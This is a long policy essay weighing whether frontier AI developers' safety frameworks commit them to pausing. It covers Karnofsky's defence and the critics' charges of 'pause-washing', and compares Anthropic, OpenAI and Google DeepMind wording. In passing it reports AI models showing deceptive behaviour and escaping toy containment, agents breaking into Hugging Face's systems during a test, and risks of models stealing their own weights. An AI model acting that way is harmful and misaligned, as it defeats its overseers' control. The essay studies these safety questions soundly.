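The rule reflects Karnofsky's wish to get the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". He thinks burdensome requirements with modest benefits backfire because they take safety staff away from more important work, tempt people to satisfy the letter of a rule and ignore its spirit, and turn others in the company against safety in general. This approach makes sense if each improvement removes some of the danger. He said he does not picture a world in which only dramatically better safety measures would avert disaster. Someone who does would see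 little value in a target chosen because the company can meet it.

Another objection is that a target without a penalty may exert no force. Suppose extra work raises the chance of meeting a target, and missing the target costs the company something. The work is then worth the increase in probability multiplied by that cost. With invented numbers:

| Target | Extra work raises the chance of success | Expected cost of missing it | Value of the extra work |
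|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable, missing it is embarrassing | from 30% to 80% | 10 | 5 |
| Reachable, missing it means a certain pause | from 30% to 80% | 100 | 50 |
| Reachable, staff give the pause a 10% chance of happening | from 30% to 80% | 10 | 5 |
| Out of reach, missing it means a certain pause | from 0% to 1% | 100 | 1 |

The last row shows Karnofsky's complaint about ASL-4, where even a severe penalty motivates almost no effort because effort barely changes the outcome. The second row shows the situation his critics wanted to preserve. He would probably say the third row is closer to reality, since he does not believe a policy like this will make any frontier company pause for a significant time. If staff share his doubts, removing the penalty does little harm.

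Karnofsky admitted that whether the new goals will be as powerful is "very much an open question". He expected missed goals to embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. He accepted that nothing in the new text forces a company to set good goals, and relied instead on employees who care and outsiders who compare what companies publish. That seems a fair description of how a conscientious company might behave, but a less conscientious one could choose easy goals and meet them all.

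Whether a level of protection is achievable also has no bearing on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a company has time to reach only half the protection a model needs, then under Karnofsky's rule it should aim for that half. Whether it should build the model anyway depends on the argument against pausing unilaterally.

### Safeguards that could take years

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the conclusion of that case when the new policy came out, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*). He added that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky's argument has more steps and begins with how long a pause might last.

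In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar. On security, he cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organisation. It describes five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. RAND wrote that SL5 "is currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Karnofsky also thought that some of the important risks from models that might seek power against their developers' wishes might not appear until systems were highly advanced, so researchers could not study them beforehand. AI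 might greatly speed up safety research, but he was not confident enough in this to let a commitment depend on it.

The premise is plausible, but a long wait is not by itself a reason to go ahead. If, as RAND found, nobody can protect a model from the strongest attackers without a government's help, a private developer could conclude that it should not build such a model until it has that help. Karnofsky's argument for building it anyway depends on his claims about what everyone else would do.

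### Rivals who see an opportunity

Karnofsky believed that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by the leader as an opportunity, not a warning. He therefore rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither race. An enforceable agreement helps everyone in a prisoner's dilemma, but there may be no agreement to make with a rival that wants to race even when others are willing to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns, suggesting that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

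A commenter under Karnofsky's post objected to the way this argument divides developers into cautious and incautious ones. A company's caution can change. If a cautious developer moves as fast as it can to keep up with an incautious rival, it is no longer cautious, and the world has two fast developers instead of one. Karnofsky could reply that the company may still test more carefully and publish more about its risks. But the argument for keeping pace applies equally to any precaution that takes enough time.

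Some also worried that Anthropic would be the first to defect. A company that announces it will not wait alone gives its rivals less reason to think that the whole industry will ever wait. Karnofsky replied that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked like a real alternative. If Anthropic decided to go ahead, the new policy would also require it to publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it had done to raise awareness and encourage regulation.

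### The value of staying in front

Anthropic argues in its new policy that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the careful ones could no longer do the research that makes AI safer. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage at length. GovAI describes this as a collective action problem, since the level of risk depends on what all the frontier developers do. Karnofsky added that the leader in a race can offer a draw more credibly than someone who is losing, so if a company lost its lead by pausing, a later, legally enforced pause might be harder to get.

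The strength of this argument depends on how the company uses its influence. A leading company's ability to offer a draw does nothing for safety if it never offers one. One commenter thought it valuable to have at least one company committed to proving that its risks were low, because otherwise releasing models without such proof would become standard industry practice. The commenter also doubted that a company could persuade others to adopt safety recommendations it did not follow itself, and compared this to preaching veganism while eating meat.

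Events later in 2026 gave some evidence about how much a company loses by slowing down alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January. He said the delays were costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier, and its shares jumped on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so investors evidently did not regard a short delay as ruinous.

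This counts against the claim that a company cannot slow down at all without regulation. It is weak evidence about Karnofsky's main worry, since the training delay was six weeks and he was discussing pauses lasting years. Amodei called the delay a proactive step and said that no security or safety risk had prompted it, so the company was using its discretion, which is consistent with Karnofsky's view. Karnofsky had always allowed that a unilateral pause might someday be a good idea, but he objected to promising one in advance because he had very low confidence that anyone could write down the right conditions.

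### Whether anyone would believe the alarm

The last premise concerns how others would interpret a pause. Karnofsky described a "grey zone" between the point where a developer can no longer show that a risk is low and the point where it can persuade others that the risk is high. His example was Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which the company activated because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models added little risk of weapons attacks. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial and much other work, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected that a company that paused in this zone would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people.

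Critics answered that a pause could be a credible alarm because it is expensive. Anyone can publish a worried essay, but a company that gives up revenue has shown that it means it. Whether this works depends on when outsiders think the company would pause. Suppose they put the chance that the risk is high at 10%, and believe the company would pause half the time if it were high and only 5% of the time if it were low. After seeing a pause, they should raise their estimate to

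(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

If outsiders think the company is alarmist and would pause 40% of the time even at low risk, the same calculation gives only 12%. (All of these numbers are invented.) A rule that requires a pause whenever tests are inconclusive would push outsiders towards the 12% estimate, because the company would often pause when the danger was small. This supports Karnofsky's case against an automatic pause in the grey zone, but it does not count against a pause based on strong evidence. He agreed that stopping to sound the alarm might one day be Anthropic's best option.

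Several commenters thought Karnofsky treated political will too much as something outside anyone's control. One argued that frontier developers could help create it by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Another noticed that he agreed with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies", but had put it two-thirds of the way through a long post. If he is right that outsiders would not believe an alarm today, a company that wants them to believe one later has a strong reason to start preparing them now.

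### What Karnofsky said in 2023 and 2024

Much of Karnofsky's earlier writing fits his later account. In his 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer, he said if-then commitments had two main benefits: they tried out a possible framework for regulation, and they helped developers plan which safeguards they would need by when. These are close to the testbed and the forcing function. He called the work "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He imagined that regulation based on tested commitments might begin in as little as about two years. In 2026 he pointed out that *We're Not Ready* had argued from consensus to regulation. If he had been hoping for a voluntary pause, he wrote, he could simply have said that the policies made one more likely.

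The primer's promise to delay if needed is harder to reconcile with this view, because it made no exception for rivals. One commenter thought it would be strange to read an unstated exception into it. Karnofsky said in his defence that his writing on the subject generally discussed escape clauses, and the primer does suggest one, under which a developer might stop adhering to its commitments if some actor outside the system was close to building more capable models.

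But that clause makes pausing the default. A developer with a comfortable lead over everyone outside the system would still have to stop, even if no one else did. In 2024 Karnofsky thought the next generation's most capable models would probably come from a small number of developers interested in such commitments, so he hoped the clause would not be needed soon. In 2026 he wrote that getting responsible developers to slow down alone when others won't was not, and never had been, part of the model as he saw it. The two positions conflict only when no reckless rival is close behind.

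In the same primer, he also described Anthropic's policy as one that "commits to pause AI deployment and development as needed". That was a fair reading, since the 2023 policy itself spelled out the implied pause. In 2026 he wished that the original policy had not given such a strong impression of unilateral commitment. He held Anthropic responsible for that impression, though his own primer had helped to spread it. His earlier writing therefore strongly supports his account of what he hoped the commitments would achieve, but gives weaker support to his account of what a company had promised by making one.

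## The view that the commitments take the place of a pause

If the commitments were never meant to bring about a pause, people who backed them because they expected one had misunderstood them. Critics warned in October 2023 that this misunderstanding would arise and would suit the companies. A developer could respond to calls for an immediate pause by pointing to its promise to stop later, under conditions it had written itself.

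This charge can be called "pause-washing", by analogy with "greenwashing". It holds that a company gets credit for a pause by making a conditional promise that does not oblige it to pause. The critics used other words. Leahy and Gabe (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, wrote that people were using RSPs to "safety-wash scaling". Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, complained of "overselling while underdelivering".

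They and the others who joined them had different complaints. Some thought the commitments put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Others thought that supporters hid what they wanted, that supporters defended an ideal policy while companies adopted a weaker one, or that thresholds move as models approach them.

### Who has to prove what

Campos worked on AI standards in European and international standards bodies, and had spent several months studying how dangerous industries, especially nuclear power, manage risk. The usual method, as he described it, starts with a decision about how likely and how severe a harm is acceptable. The organisation then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and changes the project until the risks are below the limit. If it can't show that the risks are below the limit, it has failed, even if nobody has found anything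 wrong.

Under an RSP, the developer instead names some dangerous abilities, tests for them, and keeps scaling until a test finds one. The two methods lead to the same decision when a test clearly finds danger, but differ when the tests find nothing, because the decision then depends on how much evidence of safety a clean result provides.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer's tests catch 80% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

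(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

A developer with an RSP may continue, but a regulator that accepted only a one-in-10,000 chance would stop it until the tests caught more than 99.9% of dangerous models. The 10% and 80% figures are invented, but Campos cited one in 10,000 as the yearly chance of core damage that the US nuclear regulator allows for a reactor design.

Campos also complained that Anthropic's policy described probabilities in words when it should have used numbers. Anthropic had written that a model at ASL-3 was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world, or to get past even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights. "Unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and Campos doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lower figure. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, compared Anthropic's policy with British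 government guidance and also put verifiable risk thresholds among its top recommendations.

When Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, several answered above 1%, and the highest answer was 5%. An informal poll like this can't establish the actual risk. But Anthropic had published no estimate of its own, so readers couldn't tell whether the company disagreed with these people or accepted the same risk. Campos suggested that an independent panel estimate, among other things, the yearly chance that China, Russia or North Korea would steal an ASL-3 model.

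One defender of RSPs agreed that requiring developers to prove safety would be safer and was probably appropriate, but worried that developers might need to scale to get the proof. The worry is valid if some dangers appear only in more capable models. But a developer could make the same argument at every capability level, including the last one before a catastrophe.

Anthropic later moved some way towards what Campos wanted when it activated ASL-3 without waiting for proof of danger. That puts the burden of proof on showing safety when the company decides whether it needs more safeguards. Campos's separate question was how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, and the 2023 policy set no numerical limit on that risk.

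Campos also objected to the name, because a company that calls its policy "responsible scaling" has already decided to scale. Another critic compared it to a "responsible fishing policy", which nobody would expect to lead to a halt in fishing. Campos wanted to call the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

### Asking for less than you want

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed only as Gabe said that too many of the people they had talked to about a pause reasoned the same way. These people thought that a stop to progress toward AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do what people can) would be best but wasn't going to happen, so they would push for something feasible and say little about a stop in case it made them look extreme. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, even if every sentence was true, because it predictably left other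 people with false beliefs.

They also said that when they asked for a stop, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. In their account, Amodei was using Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. If they were right, supporters of RSPs who privately wanted a stop were making it harder for anyone else to ask for one.

One commenter replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and is dishonest only if she misrepresents her preference for $20 elsewhere. Another asked whether most people at AI companies and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, really believed that all AGI progress should stop. If they didn't, Leahy and Gabe were mistaking disagreement for dishonesty.

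One of the pair returned to the subject in *On lies and liars*, disappointed by readers who had told him that lies of omission are not lies. Whether an omission counts as a lie seems less important than who the audience is. A campaigner doesn't have to tell every reader which policies she would prefer. But if a government asks her how to avoid a catastrophe and she thinks the best answer is to stop, leaving that out is serious.

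The charge of silence doesn't fit Christiano well, though he is the one supporter Leahy and Gabe singled out, writing that the "loudest silence" came from him. At almost the same moment, he published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, in which he said that voluntary RSPs were no substitute for regulation and that an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world. Karnofsky, whom they did not mention, was just as open around that time about preferring a global pause. Other supporters may have been as evasive as Leahy and Gabe claimed, but nobody can check, because most of the evidence was private conversations with people they didn't name.

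The original announcement of the idea is better evidence that the public message was misleading. ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices*, a copy of the September 2023 text, offered RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. It described them as one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of major catastrophes. Adopting one was supposed to be a strong and reliable signal that a developer would notice when scaling became too dangerous, and react.

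The group, which became METR, changed all of this in its edit of 26 October. It replaced "middle ground" with "broad appeal", compared RSPs with "business as usual", and described them as a first step for companies that was not designed for policymakers. It also wrote that adopting an RSP should "ideally" signal how likely the developer was to notice the danger. Campos had posted his essay on a forum the day before the edit, as simeon_c, and was one of several people making the same complaint.

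So the critics had a point about the impression the first text gave. But an organisation that wanted to mislead policymakers would probably not have told them a month later that voluntary commitments would be insufficient.

### The ideal policy and the written one

A commenter under *RSPs are pauses done right* worried about a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes an ambitious claim, retreats under criticism to one that is easier to defend, and returns to the ambitious claim once the critic has gone. The commenter feared that supporters would defend RSPs by describing a very good one, and that policymakers would then think too highly of the ones that existed.

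The commenter thought a good RSP would name its tests and the scores that trigger a halt. For example, a company might promise to stop scaling if a model scores above 20 on one deception test, and not to resume until the model scores below 10 on a stricter one. Anthropic's actual policy was firm on a few points, such as the schedule of tests and the security needed before ASL-3. For ASL-4, Anthropic promised only to define the level before training an ASL-3 model. The commenter pointed out that Anthropic could keep that promise with a blog post saying it would use a better version of its existing training method.

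One defender replied that nobody knew how to write the good version, so it was unfair to blame ARC Evals or Anthropic for not writing it. The critic accepted this, and thought it was a reason to tell governments that nobody had a good enough plan. Another defender called the ASL-4 section an "IOU" and said this was deliberate, because people could only see so far ahead. Outsiders did take the firm parts somewhat seriously. At the time, a prediction market gave a 35% chance that Anthropic's security commitments would make it pause for at least a month, and the critic admitted that this was somewhat persuasive.

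Hubinger's answer, which he still gave in 2026, was that Anthropic had stated clearly when it would pause. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, was a little less direct, saying that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outran Anthropic's safety procedures. But the wording was public, and GovAI also describes the first version as a commitment to pause. Hubinger is right about ASL-3, where readers could see what would stop the company and what would let it start again. But Anthropic had not yet written down what would end a pause at ASL-4, where a long one was most likely, so his critics are right about that level.

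The accusation also holds only if the same person made both claims. Hubinger wanted the commitments to lead to a real pause, while Karnofsky never counted on one, and each seems to have meant what he wrote. A policymaker who heard Hubinger's hopes and then read Anthropic's document could still have got the wrong idea without anyone intending it.

There is less evidence about what outsiders believed. When companies signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, ITPro published *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, asked in the headline whether they would stick to their promise, and reported experts' calls for stronger legislation. The journalist understood the commitments as a promise to pause, which is the impression the critics described, but was not reassured by them. One article is little evidence of what policymakers believed, and the critics had no survey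 of them either.

Campos expected supporters to respond to every weakness by saying "That's the V1" and promising to be more ambitious later. He asked for an example from any industry where that had happened within five years. He could think only of aviation, where it took decades and many crashes. Karnofsky endorsed the "V1" answer because individual companies often revise their policies much faster than industries revise their standards. Anthropic did revise its policy quickly, going from the first version to version 3.0 in under two and a half years. But version 3.0 dropped the pause, so quick revision did not bring the steady rise in ambition that Campos had doubted.

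### Triggers that would already have fired

In *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, Dickens asks what if-then commitments people would have written in 2020. He imagines a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or became somewhat able to act as an agent. AI models have since done all of these things, or nearly. He concludes that developers should act as though they had made the promise, and pause until safety researchers at least agree on what protections are needed and developers have put them fully in place.

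People could dispute whether a given model really met a condition. Dickens thinks this doesn't matter much, because the time to pause is when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it isn't definitely dangerous.

The obvious problem is that Dickens picked the triggers in hindsight, after seeing what models could do, and nobody can check what a careful person would have written in 2020. That person might also have changed their mind since, for good reason. A model escaping from a toy environment might have seemed terrifying before it had ever happened, then turned out to be fairly harmless when the system had weak abilities and good monitoring. If the rule could never be revised, a trigger chosen by mistake would halt development permanently once it was met.

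But people also get used to warnings. Campos quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen parts of the rocket erode on earlier flights. The design did not allow for erosion, but those flights had gone well anyway. Feynman argued that the earlier successes guaranteed nothing, because nobody completely understood the erosion. If developers drop a trigger because a model met it and no disaster followed, they are reasoning as the shuttle engineers did.

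It would help if developers wrote down why they set each trigger. Suppose a company worries about toy escapes because it thinks real ones will follow. It can then retire the trigger if it shows that its real containment holds against a model with the same skill. Without a written reason, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or has just grown used to the danger. No company made these promises, so Dickens doesn't show that any company broke its word, but he does give people a reason to distrust any feeling that the serious threshold is still some way off.

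### Deceit and failure

To show that a company deceived people, a critic needs evidence that its leaders believed one thing when they made the promise and let others believe another. An internal message in which they agreed to ignore the trigger would be enough. A critic can't prove deception just by pointing to a broken promise, because people often make promises sincerely and later change their minds.

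The evidence that the commitments don't work would be a case in which a model reached a threshold, the safeguards were late, and the company carried on or rewrote the rule. Ideally there would also be some reason to think that the company would have behaved no worse without the promise. This test doesn't require knowing what anyone believed, since a company can make a commitment sincerely and still back out of it, while one that publishes a policy for the good press can find that its own staff hold it to what it wrote.

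Most of the evidence from 2026 is about commitments that failed. In July, the Future of Life Institute graded the companies, and its reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it is not a neutral judge, but anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. As the critics predicted, the companies weakened their promises as their models became more capable.

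It doesn't show that the companies were lying in 2023. It might even count slightly against that, because a company that had always thought its promise was empty would have had little reason to go through the embarrassment of removing it. (It might, of course, have preferred to remove the promise before somebody caught it breaking it.)

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow down or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, and newspapers reported that it was calling for a pause. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, describes such statements as a deliberate public-relations method in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. It says the method lets worried people hear concern and investors hear acceleration while the company makes "no concrete commitments". It also notes that when CNN asked Jack Clark,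 an Anthropic co-founder, whether the company wanted the industry to slow or pause, he began by saying that Anthropic would keep building the technology.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* replied that Clark had been more consistent than the article suggested. In the same interview, Clark had compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and said that people might want a brake one day. ControlAI is right that wanting a brake to exist doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. But a company that would join a general slowdown and would not stop alone, a position Karnofsky defended openly, might say the same things as a company that was only managing its image. Vague statements alone are therefore weak evidence of deceit.

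Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability lab at Trinity College Dublin, called Anthropic's statement a "clever marketing trick" in the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*. Her complaint resembles ControlAI's, but she thought the warning was "overly exaggerated", whereas ControlAI thinks the danger is real and wants the companies to act on it. Evidence of real danger would weaken her argument and strengthen ControlAI's.

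In September, several chief executives endorsed Amodei's call to "pace the frontier". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that none of them had named a model that would be released later as a result, and that nobody had said whether slowing down meant an extra week of testing or six months between models. Naming a delayed model is a good test of such talk, since a release date is easy to check. Anthropic partly passed this test in November, when it announced delays.

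### Whether half a promise is better than none

Karnofsky thought it would be wrong to turn down a partial improvement because it fell short of a pause. He looked for compromise with people who wanted less caution than he did, since he thought that was where progress was most likely. Campos replied that this left out everyone who wanted more caution than Karnofsky did. By the same logic, he said, he could call a global limit on computing power a good compromise with everyone who disagreed with him, if he counted only people more pessimistic than he was.

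Their disagreement turns on whether the weaker measure makes the stronger one less likely. Suppose the commitments lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and a real pause would lower it by 20. The commitments are then worth having unless they reduce the chance of a real pause by more than

2 / 20 = 10 percentage points.

These figures are also invented, but they show what each side has to believe. Someone who thinks a pause was never going to happen can accept almost any improvement, because there was little chance of a pause to lose. Someone who thinks a pause was achievable and would have done much more good should worry if the commitments reduce support for it even slightly.

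One of Hubinger's critics argued that the more often groups like Anthropic and ARC Evals called a moratorium unrealistic, the less realistic it became. The clearest example is Amodei's use of the RSP to argue against the moratorium, though he might have opposed it just as firmly without an RSP.

Campos proposed a remedy that would require very little of a company. Every RSP would open with a statement that it was a voluntary measure taken in a race, that nobody could show it was sufficient, and that governments should not adopt it as policy. It would then refer to a second document setting out the measures that the company thought would be enough and that regulation should require. METR partly did this in its October edit, but it did not say exactly which measures would be enough.

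## Whether developers accepted a pause in writing

Developers differed in what they wrote they would do if a dangerous capability was close and the safeguards were not ready. Some openly accepted a pause, some accepted one with reservations, and some did not say whether they would pause.

### Anthropic's 2023 policy

Anthropic accepted a pause openly. In its policy's list of initial commitments, Anthropic (2023) wrote, "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" it had put in place. This is firmer than the sentence people usually cite, in which following the scheme "implies" a commitment to pause, and the word "before" rules out the narrow-scope reading. When Anthropic revised the policy a year later, it summarised the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept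 the risk acceptable, which is the wide-scope rule.

Anthropic's blog post announcing the policy used the softer phrase "implicitly requires", which PC Gamer quoted in 2026. In the same post, the company assured customers that the policy would not disrupt the availability of its products, and compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. This assurance is compatible with the promise to pause, because the pause applied to future models and customers would have kept the ones they had.

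The promise was also broad, since Anthropic counted better algorithms as "scaling" along with more computing power. On paper, nobody at the company had to decide to stop, because a triggered test was enough to start the pause if the containment measures were not ready. Restarting was harder. Whether the alarm turned out to be false or real, Anthropic had to update the policy before training resumed, and updates needed the approval of its board after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing the company's directors. So the executives could not have restarted training on their own authority. (The board could of course have approved the update in an afternoon.)

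Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to document and test its procedure for pausing. But it did not specify a cash reserve or how long a pause it should be able to survive, so outsiders could not tell whether it was ready to stop for a month or for two years.

The company seems to have thought that this might really happen. It described the security standard and the red-teaming requirement for the next level of models as "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. It also warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, because at the time it was generally impossible to produce evidence that a model is safe.

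Anthropic's policy no longer includes the promise. In version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026, Anthropic built it around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, and moved its notes on the old safety levels to an appendix.

### How one verb changes the promise

Suppose a school tells parents that it will close if the heating fails, and then stays open when the heating does fail. It has broken its word, which it would not have done if it had said only that it *may* close.

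The same thing happens in a safety framework. If safeguards are late, a developer that wrote "we will pause" has to pause to comply, while one that wrote "we may pause" complies whether it pauses or continues. "We may consider pausing" is weaker still, because it doesn't even require the developer to discuss a pause. "Our response could involve a pause" only describes a possibility, so it remains true even if the developer never pauses.

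These sentences show staff that a pause is a respectable thing to propose, and they make it a little harder for a company to call the idea absurd later. But they contain nothing outsiders can check, and they postpone the decision until stopping has become expensive.

An "or" can have a similar effect even when the verb is firm. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached its early-warning thresholds before the mitigations were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or implement additional protocols, such as more precise warning tests. That wording alone would let the company choose better tests every time, but Google DeepMind also said its response was meant to ensure that no model reached a critical capability without the right security, and that no such model was deployed without the right deployment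 mitigations. More precise tests can show that a model is further from a critical capability than it looked, but if the model is about to reach one, only a hold would serve that purpose.

Google DeepMind accepted a pause with reservations. Its 2025 revisions set a firmer rule for release: a model that reached a critical capability level would become generally available only after a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable.) For development, an alert would lead to a "response plan", whose contents the company left largely open.

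### OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published three months after Anthropic's policy, set a similar rule in a different way. OpenAI would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would rate the model both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or below with safeguards, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below.

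The rule contains both kinds of pause. If safeguards could not lower a model's risk from critical to high, OpenAI had to stop making the model more capable, though it could keep working on making it safer. It would continue other development only if "we can reasonably assure ourselves" that this was safe.

OpenAI described such a pause in a hypothetical example. Its staff discover a much more effective way of prompting models and project that, with this technique, a model now in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity when it is finished in six months. The safety advisers and the chief executive accept the forecast. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has mitigations that would keep the risk at high or below, and strengthens its security against everyone who would now want to steal the weights. The forecast alone is enough to stop training, months before any test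 has shown the capability. The example describes the pause that an if-then commitment implies, with a buffer, although OpenAI is often thought to have promised less than Anthropic did.

OpenAI qualified the rule in the pages on who decides. It set up a Safety Advisory Group of people from across the company and asked it to recommend measures as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" without compromising safety. It added that pausing deployment or development would be "the last resort (but potentially necessary)". This does not contradict the rule, since a company that can fix the problem by adding safeguards should do that first. But it encourages a long search for alternatives to a pause, and the case that matters here is the one where those alternatives are not ready in time.

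By default, the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose made the decision. The leadership could act without the advisers, and OpenAI stated that the advisers had no power to "filibuster". The board could reverse a decision. A chief executive who has to raise money and keep customers would find it awkward to declare that no safeguard is adequate, so the board's power to reverse decisions was the main protection against wishful thinking.

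### A halt until the safeguards are "specified"

OpenAI replaced that document in April 2025 with a new version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels, High and Critical. Before release, a model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model at the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

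"Halt" is explicit, but "specified" weakens the commitment, because writing down what protections a model needs is much quicker than building them. Suppose, using invented dates, that a model reaches the Critical level in month 24, OpenAI finishes writing the standard in month 26, and the protections are ready in month 60. The halt lasts 2 months if it ends when the standard is written, but 36 months if it ends when the protections are ready.

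Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI required that systems at the Critical level have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks *during development*. The two passages together seem to mean that OpenAI must stop until it has written the standard, and can then continue only under adequate safeguards. That reading gives the 36-month answer. But a reader has to combine passages several pages apart to reach it, and a company in a hurry could quote only the shorter one.

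OpenAI also implied a pause at the High level, though it did not call it one. It required appropriate security controls for High models "as they are developed", well before release. If those controls were late, the company could comply only by holding back development.

The new version also changed the triggers, which can change how often a developer expects to stop even if its wording about stopping stays the same. In cybersecurity, the 2023 critical level included finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025, doing so in many hardened, real-world critical systems was enough, so the halt would apply to a weaker model. OpenAI raised the trigger for AI that improves AI. In 2023, a model was critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and validating a way to halve the computing power needed.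 In 2025, it had to be a superhuman research scientist, or to produce a whole generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the revision, presented it as bringing stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. As before, advisers made recommendations and the leadership decided, with a board committee overseeing them. The fairest reading of both versions is that OpenAI accepted a pause with reservations. It stated the duty to stop more clearly than people tend to remember, but was less clear about when it could start again.

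### OpenAI's rewrite

In the 2025 document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 update as the framework it was applying. OpenAI did not break its word, because it had only said it expected to make the update. But Astra had reached the level at which OpenAI's own rule required a halt, and the company was still using the version it had expected to update by then.

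Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described the safeguards the company was adding and said it would "evolve" the framework to bring them together. This followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Journalists described the change more strongly, as a rewrite, in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

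The August post contains a small pause rule that is more precise than anything in the framework. A monitoring system watches the most capable models while they train or use tools. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity".

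This rule puts the burden of proof where Campos wanted it, since uncertainty stops the work. It also sets a deadline and identifies who must act. However, it covers only one activity at a time, and "expected to" is less binding than "must". Applying the rule doesn't require deciding whether development as a whole should continue.

OpenAI also required its strictest security for work involving Astra and kept many of those workloads paused until it had moved them to environments that met the new standard. This condition for resuming work requires engineers to build something, which is much better than requiring them to specify something.

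By November the company had described a more general arrangement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into three stages: research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. In principle, OpenAI has to stop at each review if the safeguards are missing. But the company again used "may", writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which makes consulting the group optional. Under the 2025 framework, the group was responsible for assessing whether the safeguards were sufficient.

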